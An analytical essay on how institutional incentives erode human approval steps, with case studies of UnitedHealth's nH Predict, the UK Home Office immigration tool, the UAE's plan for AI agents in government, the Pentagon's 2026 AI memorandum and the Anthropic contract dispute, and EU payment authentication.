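The order dates UnitedHealthcare's first use of nH Predict to July 2019, while the Senate report describes the company moving this care to naviHealth in 2021. The choice of date affects any before-and-after comparison of refusals, because UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing had already tripled by 2020.

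The case has moved slowly since then. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs asked to replace William Hull, one of the patients suing, with the executors of his estate.

In August UnitedHealth sought permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence could matter because the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for plans that didn't provide the promised review. The plaintiffs opposed the request in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), arguing that the company had known about their theory for years. At that point the court had not decided whether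 UnitedHealth broke its contracts or whether the case could go ahead on behalf of all affected members.

### A written reason only for saying no

Even without a numerical target, a government office can make rejecting an algorithm's recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which immigration cases officials should consider and what to do next. In November 2024 The Guardian reported on manuals and other documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained under freedom of information law. Officials reportedly had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason.

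Suppose accepting a recommendation takes ten seconds and rejecting one takes ten minutes. An official who rejects six in a day spends an hour on them, and colleagues who accept everything will look faster.

The Home Office replied that the tool follows fixed rules and doesn't use machine learning to make decisions, and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its merits. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the concern that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting one. Asking officials to explain rejections is sensible because the explanations help designers find mistakes in the tool. Asking them to explain a random sample of acceptances as well would make the effort less unequal and might reveal mistakes that everyone had accepted. The manuals show the incentive to accept recommendations, but not how often officials accepted one they doubted.

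### Profit or measurement

UnitedHealth had a financial motive. In 2022 the average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with about $1,900 for 30 days of care at home. Ross and Herman estimated that naviHealth saved UnitedHealth several hundred million dollars a year. Its executives openly wanted shorter stays, so at least some people wanted the result of the weaker check. The company denies that it wanted to refuse necessary care.

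Profit explains the company's goal better than it explains why a salaried therapist would stop asking for more days. The target gave therapists a personal reason to stop. naviHealth was already selling insurers a way to save money before UnitedHealth bought it in 2020, but former employees said they had more discretion then. This suggests a profit motive alone wasn't enough to remove their discretion. But UnitedHealth may also have wanted the savings more than the previous owner did, so comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of a stronger profit motive.

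The change from 3% to 1% would be a better comparison, because the owner stayed the same. Researchers with the company's records could check whether case managers requested fewer extensions for similar patients in 2023 than in 2022. They would have to allow for the publicity and federal scrutiny that began in 2023, which may have made staff more willing to request extensions.

Readmissions could also help show whether the target or profit explains the shorter stays, because the two may conflict when patients return to hospital. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor with a UnitedHealthcare plan, went home in 2022 after naviHealth's third attempt to end payment for his rehabilitation. The next day he went to hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. Nobody has shown that a longer stay in rehabilitation would have prevented this, but Medicare Advantage insurers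 normally have to pay for hospital care as well. If tighter targets led to readmissions that cost UnitedHealth more than the shorter stays saved, the target would explain those stays much better than profit would.

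## The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents in half of government

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is trying to build something close to an AI-run institution. On April 23, 2026, its Cabinet announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said AI models could already carry out a series of actions without human intervention.

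The UAE will score the people who redesign whole services and can decide whether those services include a human checkpoint. NaviHealth's target applied to front-line staff, who could only decide how carefully to use their discretion.

### How the government scores its leaders

Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general (the senior officials who run ministries and agencies) and entities on their ability to adopt the change and how quickly they implement the new standards. It will also consider how well they understand AI and use it to reorganize work. Sheikh Mohammed's slightly different list on X, quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, includes "quality of implementation" alongside speed of adoption.

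Quality counts, at least in one version, but it could mean that an agent rarely crashes or that it rarely gives a permit to someone who shouldn't have one. A director general could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Later announcements added numerical targets for speed and quality. In May, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs and chair of the project's taskforce, presented a goal of making complex decisions ten times as fast and improving their accuracy and quality by 100%, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). The strategy the Cabinet approved on November 25 aims to cut the time government operations take by at least 50% and improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government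 Concierge* (2026).

The accuracy targets are hard to interpret. An office that gets 95% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate in the ordinary sense. Perhaps the government means a 90% cut in errors, which would lower this office's error rate from 5% to 0.5%. That would be an excellent result and would make some human checkpoints unnecessary.

The office would need somebody to redo a random sample of its decisions to know whether it had succeeded. In a sample of 1,000, the reviewer should find about 50 errors before the change and about five after, so the test needn't be expensive. Neither announcement says who would do this. Speed is much easier to measure, because the computer already records when an application arrives and when the answer goes out.

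Each ministry may end up filling this gap itself. Within a month of the April announcement, the Cabinet adopted a framework that puts a team in every ministry and federal entity, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The minister or head of the entity leads the team, which sets targets and chooses indicators to evaluate the change, ensure efficiency and raise productivity. A minister who worries about mistakes could add an error rate. But the chosen measures will also make ministers look good or bad, and an accurate error rate is one of the riskier ones to choose.

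### Rewards for removing procedures

The UAE was rewarding officials for cutting procedures before it announced the AI plan. According to the UAE Government, its Zero Government Bureaucracy programme required ministries to cancel at least 2,000 government measures, halve the time procedures take and remove all unnecessary bureaucracy by the end of 2024. The programme classifies federal entities by how well they reduce bureaucracy, according to Khaleej Times. Sheikh Mohammed also offered a bonus of one million dirhams (about $272,000) for employees or teams who excelled at cutting bureaucracy, as Gulf News' *Sheikh Mohammed orders cancellation of 2,000 government procedures* reported at the launch.

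Officials far exceeded the target. *Every hour saved, every procedure simplified* (Ghaith, 2025) reports that the programme eliminated more than 4,000 procedures in its first cycle and saved customers 12 million hours, which the government values at 1.12 billion dirhams. Sheikh Mohammed said the programme had also cut service delivery time by more than 70%, according to the Dubai Media Office.

At those figures, an hour of a customer's time is worth about 93 dirhams ($25). Putting a price on waiting is better than ignoring it, as the FDA may have done before 1992. But the headline results don't include a comparable estimate of any harm the 4,000 procedures had prevented.

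Officials call the cancelled procedures unnecessary, and most of them probably were. An office gains nothing by asking for a copy of an identity card that the government issued. But removing an inspector's approval counts the same as removing a duplicate form, and the people who decide whether a procedure is unnecessary can win a prize for removing it.

Ministries report their own success in similar terms. The Ministry of Community Empowerment announced that it had saved 376 working days of processing time and eliminated 292 steps. It also held 53 "customer councils" with 2,124 participants and adopted 37% of their proposals. The government puts a lot of weight on what it calls customer happiness. Asking customers is a sensible way to find pointless steps, but customers are people who applied for something and wanted it soon. The neighbours of a dangerous warehouse aren't customers of the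 office that licensed it, so a happiness rating wouldn't include their views.

Some services had already removed people from transactions by 2025. The labour ministry (MoHRE, 2025) reported about 13 million transactions "without human intervention" between January and December 10 of that year. Its system for work permit quotas, which affect how many permits a company can get, cut processing time from ten days to one second.

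This may well have been the right decision. Little is lost by removing a clerk who only compared two databases, and the applications may have spent most of the ten days in a queue. But if some clerks also noticed companies with no real business that wanted permits in order to sell them, measuring the time saved wouldn't reveal the loss of that check. The ministry linked its automation to the second phase of the Zero Bureaucracy programme, so the pressure to remove people predates the 50% target.

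The two efforts have since been combined. On May 19, 2026, Sheikh Mohammed honoured the latest award winners and launched a new phase of the programme focused on AI, according to Emirates247's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches AI-driven ‘Zero Bureaucracy’ phase to build smarter government* (2026).

### One approval in a permit service

Gulf News' *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services* suggests that a business owner could one day get a licence within minutes. Suppose a director general runs a warehouse licensing service that receives 40,000 applications a year. Each takes ten days, including two for a fire-safety engineer's approval. AI agents could do everything except that approval in minutes.

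The director general can keep the engineers and still meet the 50% target for time, because an application would take about two days, a cut of 80%. The service would probably count toward the adoption target too, because the November strategy refers to models "supported by" AI agents, which is looser than the autonomy in the April announcement.

The government also scores leaders on speed and gives prizes for cutting procedures. These measures set no point at which a service is fast enough, and a two-day permit looks slow beside a one-second quota. Even the fixed target would be a problem if the engineers needed six of the ten days, because the agents could then cut the total by only 40%.

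Suppose the engineers cost 1.8 million dirhams a year and each applicant spends an hour answering their questions. At the price implied by the Zero Bureaucracy figures, the applicants' hours are worth about 3.7 million dirhams a year, so ending the approval would save 5.5 million a year. Suppose also that the approval prevents, on average, one fire every ten years that would cost 100 million. It then prevents losses of 10 million a year, which is more than ending it would save, so the service should keep it.

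The director general's figures would favour the approval only if its visible share were above 55%. There is about an 81% chance that no such fire would happen during the two-year assessment even without the engineers, so a director general who removes them will most likely be able to report faster permits, thousands of hours saved and no accidents.

The director general also has a selfish reason to keep the engineers. If software licenses a warehouse that later burns down, people will ask who removed the engineers. The plan may weaken this fear of blame, because after an accident an official can say that he was instructed to automate the service.

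The best choice might be to let the agents approve ordinary warehouses and send the engineers only the 5% that store fuel or chemicals. If those 2,000 applications take two days each and the rest take minutes, the average wait is under three hours, and the engineers still review the most dangerous buildings. So an agency can meet a target for average time and still check a few cases slowly. But somebody has to list which cases are dangerous, and the director general would be under the same pressure to keep that list short.

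### Which decisions stay with people

UAE officials do say that people will remain in charge. At Davos in January 2026, Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said that AI may inform decisions but that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). She was talking about AI in lawmaking, three months before the Cabinet announced the plan.

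Al Hammadi now leads the part of the project that aims to move half of the government's institutional operations to AI agents. Those operations include finance, procurement and internal audit. Internal auditors check other people's work, so moving their work to agents could affect many human checkpoints at once. An agent could examine every payment, while a human auditor could read only a sample, but the agent might also miss the same errors as the agents that made the payments.

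In August, Huda Al Hashimi, who leads the work on strategy and governance, summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The Week's *Human-centric AI* explains that agents get more freedom to carry out and coordinate work, while officials set priorities and use their judgement on consequential matters.

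All of this is compatible with very different amounts of human control. A minister who sets the policy and answers for the results still has authority, even if no application passes through a human checkpoint. Whether there is a checkpoint would matter a great deal to a resident whose visa an agent had wrongly cancelled.

A list of decisions that agents can't make without a person's approval would settle much of this. None of these statements provides one or says who could change it. In September the government described a new guide for designing services with AI agents. The English summary from the UAE Government (2026) says agents should carry out "authorised" actions and services should provide "human support when needed". It doesn't say who authorizes the actions, or which ones they should never authorize. "Human support" might mean an employee who helps confused applicants but has no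 power to stop an agent.

The May framework will probably leave these choices to each ministry's team. If it does, a minister could shorten the list of decisions left to humans during the two years when the government is scoring that minister on speed. An outside body that controlled the list would have less reason to shorten it.

Firmer rules may be coming in some areas. The Cabinet has approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care, which will cover safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights. In November it also added a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies. Such a section could require vendors to build in approval steps, or it could reward the cheapest and fastest bid. Abu Dhabi has its own government and AI programme, and Gulf News' *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* notes that governments will need clear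 rules on when an agent requires human approval.

### Progress by late 2026

The first four agents, launched on May 20, are modest compared with the April announcement. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes one that supports procurement teams, one that helps verify data and review taxes, one that finds information for customer service staff and one that manages IT services and assists technicians. As described, none of the agents has the final say over a contract or a tax bill, and they mostly speed up the work surrounding human decisions.

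In June the government gave 50 federal entities 90 days each to choose, design and begin implementing an AI service. The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs then each set a target of moving 75% of their operations and services to AI agents, compared with 50% nationally, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Both also created awards for staff who build the best agents. The ministry's award is for "measurable impact", so it will seldom go to staff whose agents make officials stop and think.

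Most of the project's work by September was preparation. The first phase covered training, surveying government services and setting priorities, and the ministries' own projects were left for the next phase, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that on November 27 the government named 17 partners that will supply AI technology through FedAI, a shared federal platform.

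Residents will notice the change most when they start using mira, a personal assistant for government services. It will launch in March 2027 with a first group of services including residency, identity documents and passport renewals, and the government wants all its services on it by the end of that year, according to Saseendran (2026) in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. The assistant will work out what people need and prepare their documents, which could make applying much easier without changing who approves the application. Amr Kamel, who runs Microsoft in the UAE, expects the change to go further and end processes that involve human interaction at each stage, The National (2026) reports, though Microsoft has an interest in selling the technology.

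The plan therefore gives offices strong incentives to remove human checkpoints, but the effects aren't yet known. Nobody has shown that the 2026 criteria led an office to drop a useful approval, or that mistakes have become more common. The labour ministry did take people out of millions of transactions, but that was before the plan, and its headline figures cover speed and volume.

Rivalry with other governments also plays a part. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, told officials in May that early adopters would lead international rankings and that governments that fell behind would face a widening gap. A slow ministry doesn't lose customers, because no competitor can issue a UAE residence visa. The pressure on a director general comes mostly from the government's own scores and prizes, which it created partly because it wants to be first in the world.

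Because mira will add services in phases, the government could test its effects fairly easily. Experienced officials could redo a random sample of residency and passport decisions from before and after each service joined, without knowing which period each came from. The government would also record whether each decision had still needed a person's approval. Error rates in services that had not yet joined would show how much errors were changing without mira. If errors fell in the services that had dropped human approval, that would be good evidence that the approvals weren't worth the delay, except perhaps for catching rare and serious mistakes such as giving a passport to someone with a forged identity.

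## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its buying criteria

The United Arab Emirates plans to score officials on how quickly they adopt AI, while the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, scores projects and suppliers. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum that ties rankings, purchases and budgets to speed and use. This can weaken human checkpoints even if nobody removes one, because money may move from projects that have them to projects that don't.

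The Department of War (2026) gives rivalry as its reason, describing military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that this kind of competition can make an institution less willing to evaluate its systems thoroughly. But from month to month, AI project leaders compete with one another rather than with China, seeking rank and money under the department's own rules.

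### Monthly scores for speed

The memorandum starts seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, gives about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Another develops AI agents for battle management, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Project leaders report progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The reports focus on how fast each project puts AI into use and how long its operations take. The military services and commands must each choose at least three more projects, and the department's chief AI office ranks those by "speed and impact".

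The memorandum leaves the chief AI office to decide what impact means, and it doesn't require a count of errors, accidents or near misses. The office could include harm in its definition. A targeting tool that often picks the wrong building should then score badly, but only if someone records those errors.

Hegseth acknowledges a trade-off in the memorandum, telling staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system does what people intend. His judgement is probably right for a model that summarizes maintenance logs, since its mistakes do little harm and staff without it lose hours, but it is much more doubtful for a model that recommends targets. He applies the same judgement to every project, so anyone who thinks their project is an exception has to argue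 against the secretary's stated view.

The memorandum also makes it harder to refuse a data request than to grant one. An office that denies a request from the chief AI office must justify the denial to Michael within seven days, but an office that hands the data over doesn't have to justify doing so. The UK Home Office reportedly used the same arrangement for its immigration tool. Some refusals are surely just hoarding, as Hegseth complained in a speech, but others may protect an informant's identity.

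### New models within thirty days

The department wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and the memorandum makes this "a primary procurement criterion". A supplier that takes 60 days is at a disadvantage even if it spends the extra month on testing.

Part of the wait is a human checkpoint. Cloud companies and the department test each new version of Anthropic's model Claude before the department approves it for operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with human responses.

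If testers can run 100 realistic scenarios a day, they can run 3,000 in 30 days. If the system fails in none of them, the rule Lijo used would let the testers rule out failure rates above one in 1,000. If contracts, security checks and installation take 20 of the 30 days, the testers can run only 1,000 scenarios, and even with no failures they can rule out only rates above three in 1,000.

The deadline might encourage better testing, because automated tests could run 3,000 scenarios in an afternoon. Tests that need soldiers, vehicles and bad weather are harder to speed up.

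### Budgets that follow use

The memorandum says the department will decide which AI systems to fund and which to retire "principally" by how much people use them and how they affect missions.

The department might buy two tools that identify vehicles in drone footage. One waits for an analyst to confirm each identification and gets through 40 a day. The other publishes identifications immediately, leaves analysts to correct any that look wrong, and gets through 200. By usage, the tool without the checkpoint looks five times as valuable. If the department spends equally on the two kinds of tool at first, but each year moves a fifth of the money for tools with the checkpoint to tools without it, tools with the checkpoint will get only about a quarter of the money after three years, although nobody has removed or discussed a confirmation step.

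The result could easily be the opposite if the measure of mission impact counted wrong identifications and the confirmed identifications were much more accurate. The memorandum leaves the definition of mission impact open.

Budget officials will also review the funding of any military exercise that doesn't make meaningful use of AI. A commander who leaves out an AI system because it isn't ready could therefore lose funding, but the memorandum doesn't require a similar review of exercises that used a system too early.

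In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects contracts to depend more on how often a supplier updates its models and whether it allows unconstrained lawful use, which may conflict with companies' own safety guardrails. But the firm also expects the department to keep asking for features that let operators control and oversee a system, so suppliers still have some reason to build them.

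### A board that can waive policy but not law

Michael must also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly. It can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those that don't come from a law, and send other obstacles to more senior officials for immediate resolution.

Under the memorandum, the department must eliminate "blockers" to test and evaluation, certification, contracting and authorizations to operate, among other things. An authorization to operate is an official's permission to run software on the department's networks, so it is a human checkpoint. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, interprets the passage as calling these forms of oversight blockers. The grammar also allows a milder reading, in which the blockers are whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and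 fielding", which suggests that the earlier items are also policies that get in the way. Hegseth's speech a few days later, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, has the same ambiguity, though he also promised a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress".

The word "non-statutory" is important because it limits which rules the board can waive. Suppose Congress and a Pentagon official each wrote a rule requiring an independent tester to sign off before a new drone carries live weapons. The board could waive the official's rule at its next meeting, but only Congress could repeal its own, even though the drone is equally dangerous in both cases.

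The board that can waive rules slowing the projects down also answers to Michael, who sets it up and receives the projects' monthly speed reports. The memorandum doesn't require the board to consult the office that wrote a rule, or to estimate what the rule has prevented.

A president can remove a policy quickly even without a board. In 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25, whose guidance told national security agencies which AI risks to reduce and provided for independent reviews. The guidance let agencies waive its safeguards, and Congress did not close those loopholes, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The replacement still calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor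 and correct, but a later president could rescind it just as easily.

A requirement in law is harder to waive, but it isn't necessarily a checkpoint. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. Many speed up adoption, while others require the department to write standards and policies. Section 1512 required a review of how the department secures its AI systems, with findings due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The board can't waive that review, but reporting the findings to Congress doesn't stop anyone from deploying an unsafe system.

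### Where the autonomous weapons directive stands

The best-known policy on human judgement in US weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is also non-statutory. It replaced a 2012 version and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). So the phrase needn't mean that a person approves each strike. Breaking Defense reported that the official Michael Horowitz told reporters at the new version's release that it doesn't ban any particular weapon. The directive does set a clearer human checkpoint before weapons are used, by requiring an extra review for those with enough autonomy.

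Trump's June memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The department does not appear to have made a new version public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive the directive's requirements, except where a law separately imposes them.

An update could also weaken the review without abolishing it. If the new text defines "autonomous weapon" more narrowly, fewer weapons will need the extra review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to disagreement over what the term covers.

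In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would write the human-judgement rule and the existing reviews into statute, so the department could not drop them on its own. It would require that operators be able to intervene and shut a weapon down, and would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The department would also have to record failures and near misses, which would make some of the benefit of its checks easier to see.

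The draft law relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. But the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed the law and accepted the cut, the office would have more work and far fewer people to do it. Its approval could then become a formality, even though no board could waive it.

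### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic

The January memorandum also gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows.

If the department waives its own rule through the waiver board and the supplier has agreed to any lawful use, only a statute or another legal obligation still limits how the department can use the system.

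Anthropic refused to drop two limits in its contracts, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or stop it from breaking the terms. The limit on weapons gave the department a reason to keep a human checkpoint wherever Claude helped to select targets.

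Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. A crane manufacturer similarly sets a load limit because it knows how the machine fails.

Michael had a more practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If so, an exception would have required a human checkpoint at a private company, possibly during a battle. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

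On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating it a supply-chain risk. The law defines that as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department made the designation formal on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed the company's chief executive about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

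The department had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed:

- On August 27 the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and violated the first statute. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.
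- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

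At the May hearing, two of the appeals judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. One called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated this unpredictability as a reason to let the department distrust a supplier, but it is also a good reason to test the models and keep people involved in approving what they do.

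Neither case will decide whether autonomous weapons need human approval. The California court said the department is free to choose its suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't restore the two limits. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Those suppliers have now seen the financial risk of raising them. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trump's June memorandum adds a more general threat. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring interprets it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use.

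The dispute is poor evidence that checks disappear without anyone intending it, because Hegseth knew about the limits and rejected them on principle. The later effect on other suppliers fits the argument better, since a company that leaves a limit out of its next bid may never discuss it with anyone.

### The case for moving faster

The department has good reasons to want fewer approvals. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Michael said the department had historically failed to use AI to its full potential, and that about 800,000 people had used GenAI.mil within roughly a month of its launch. The complaint about bureaucracy also predates Hegseth. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the department, identified 13 internal barriers to innovation, in areas such as security, purchasing and hiring.

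Some approvals probably add little protection. If the Army has already authorized a piece of software, the Navy may learn nothing by repeating the process, and the memorandum calls for offices to accept one another's authorizations. Unclear rules can also stop work they were never meant to stop. Lawfare reports that some leaders treated the autonomous weapons directive's extra review as a barrier to developing such systems at all.

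Delay can also kill soldiers. Suppose bases face 500 attacking drones a month, the current defence system misses 4% of them and a new version misses 2%. If the new version works, a three-month approval process lets through 30 extra drones, ten for each month of waiting. Suppose also that one new version in ten has a flaw and misses 20% for a month before anyone notices, which lets through 80 more drones than the current system. On average the approval process prevents 8 drones from getting through but lets through 27, so the department should drop it or make it much faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a separate memorandum in November 2026 to reform the long approval process for anti-drone weapons.

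A unit with a bad drone defence system is harmed by it and finds out quickly, because missed drones explode nearby. When an AI system recommends the wrong house as a target, the people who live there suffer, and the unit may record a successful strike. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for drone defence than for choosing ground targets.

Another argument for "any lawful use" is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic itself accepted that the department makes military decisions. If five suppliers each set their own limits, a commander would have to know which company's model was inside each tool before using it. It would be better for elected lawmakers to set these limits, though they may take years to do so.

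Even the board has some merit. Without it, staff who find a rule unworkable may ignore it or sign without looking. A board that grants a waiver at least makes a deliberate decision that somebody can later ask it to explain.

### What the board has waived

No waiver by the board appears to have become public. The memorandum doesn't require the board to publish its decisions, and some of them probably concern classified projects. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board has spent the year abolishing duplicate forms or waiving safety tests for weapons.

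To judge whether the waivers were wise, the department could count how many projects each waived rule had stopped or changed in the previous three years. If a rule had affected no projects in 500 reviews, the board was probably right to waive it, unless the rule was meant to prevent something very rare. If it had affected 50 projects, an independent tester could examine a sample of those that went ahead without it and count the problems the old review would have caught.

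## European payment authentication, a confirmation step that survived

European shoppers still have to approve many online purchases on their phones, although shops have an incentive to drop this step because it gives buyers time to change their minds. The requirement, called strong customer authentication, comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a 2015 law, and applies across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

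### What the payer has to do

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payers to identify themselves with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, they must also be able to see the amount and the recipient. Their approval produces a code that works only for that amount and recipient, so the payment fails if a thief changes the recipient afterwards.

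The confirmation step is a human checkpoint because the payment waits until the customer approves it. Customers have their own money at stake, and nobody evaluates them on speed.

Payment providers, such as banks and card companies, may skip the confirmation step for some payments, including contactless payments of up to €50, online payments of up to €30, parking fees, repeat payments of the same amount to the same recipient, and payments to anyone on a list of trusted recipients that the payer has approved. The exemptions for small payments are also limited, so the payer has to confirm again after online purchases totalling €100, or five in a row.

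As a result, the step has survived mainly for larger payments. In 2024, payers authenticated about 64% of electronic card payments by value but only 40% by number, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*.

### What the shops stood to lose

Merchants objected early, and a Finextra trade blog described them and their payment providers looking for ways to opt out of the draft rules and keep a frictionless checkout. During the drafting, officials raised the limit for small online payments from €10 to €30 (Consult Hyperion, *PSD2 risk and reward*, 2017). The rules formally applied from September 14, 2019, but regulators gave online card payments extra time, and the EBA (2025) dates the requirement to 2020.

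Suppose a shop takes 10,000 online orders a month, each worth €80, and earns €16 on each. If the confirmation step makes 1% of buyers give up, the shop loses €1,600. If fraud would otherwise make up 0.1% of sales by value and the step stops half of it, the step prevents €400 of losses. The shop would want to drop the step even if it bore all the fraud losses itself.

A shop that adds a confirmation step alone loses some buyers to shops without one. If the law requires every shop to have the step, those buyers can't switch, so each shop probably loses fewer sales.

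It is hard to say whether the step prevents enough fraud to justify the purchases people still abandon because of it. The EBA and ECB publish detailed figures on fraud, but their report has no chapter on abandoned purchases. The invoice office's records, by contrast, included the delay and omitted the harm. Reporting fraud but not abandoned purchases helps the step survive, but it could also keep the step in place for payments where it does more harm than good.

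### Fraud with and without the step

In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the EEA was twice as high without authentication as with it. When the shop's payment provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, the rate was three times as high by value.

Credit transfers, which move money directly from one account to another, showed the opposite pattern, with more fraud in authenticated payments than in unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB explain that providers usually require authentication for larger or riskier transfers and skip it for safer ones, such as a transfer between someone's own accounts. Suppose a bank requires authentication for €1 billion of risky transfers that would otherwise lose €40,000 to fraud, and skips it for €1 billion of safe transfers that lose €10,000. If authentication stops half the fraud, the risky transfers still lose €20,000,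 twice as much as the safe ones.

The comparison for cards isn't a causal estimate either. Providers often skip authentication when a payment looks safe, which should make it look less useful than it is. But thieves also look for payments that don't require authentication, and some of them would find another method if every payment required it. Fraud also varies widely among payments without authentication, from almost none in contactless shop payments to a lot in some kinds of online payment.

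### An exemption that depends on the fraud rate

A provider can also skip the step for online payments of up to €500 if its fraud rate is low enough. The limits are stricter for larger payments:

| Largest payment that can skip the step | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

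A provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent online payments over 90 days by the value of all its online payments of that type, including authenticated ones. Stolen money counts even if the provider recovers it. The provider's software must also check each payment for warning signs, such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or a risky location.

Suppose a bank handles €100 million of online card payments in 90 days and €50,000 of them are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can skip the confirmation step for payments of up to €250 that look safe. To do the same for payments of up to €500, it would have to cut fraud to €10,000.

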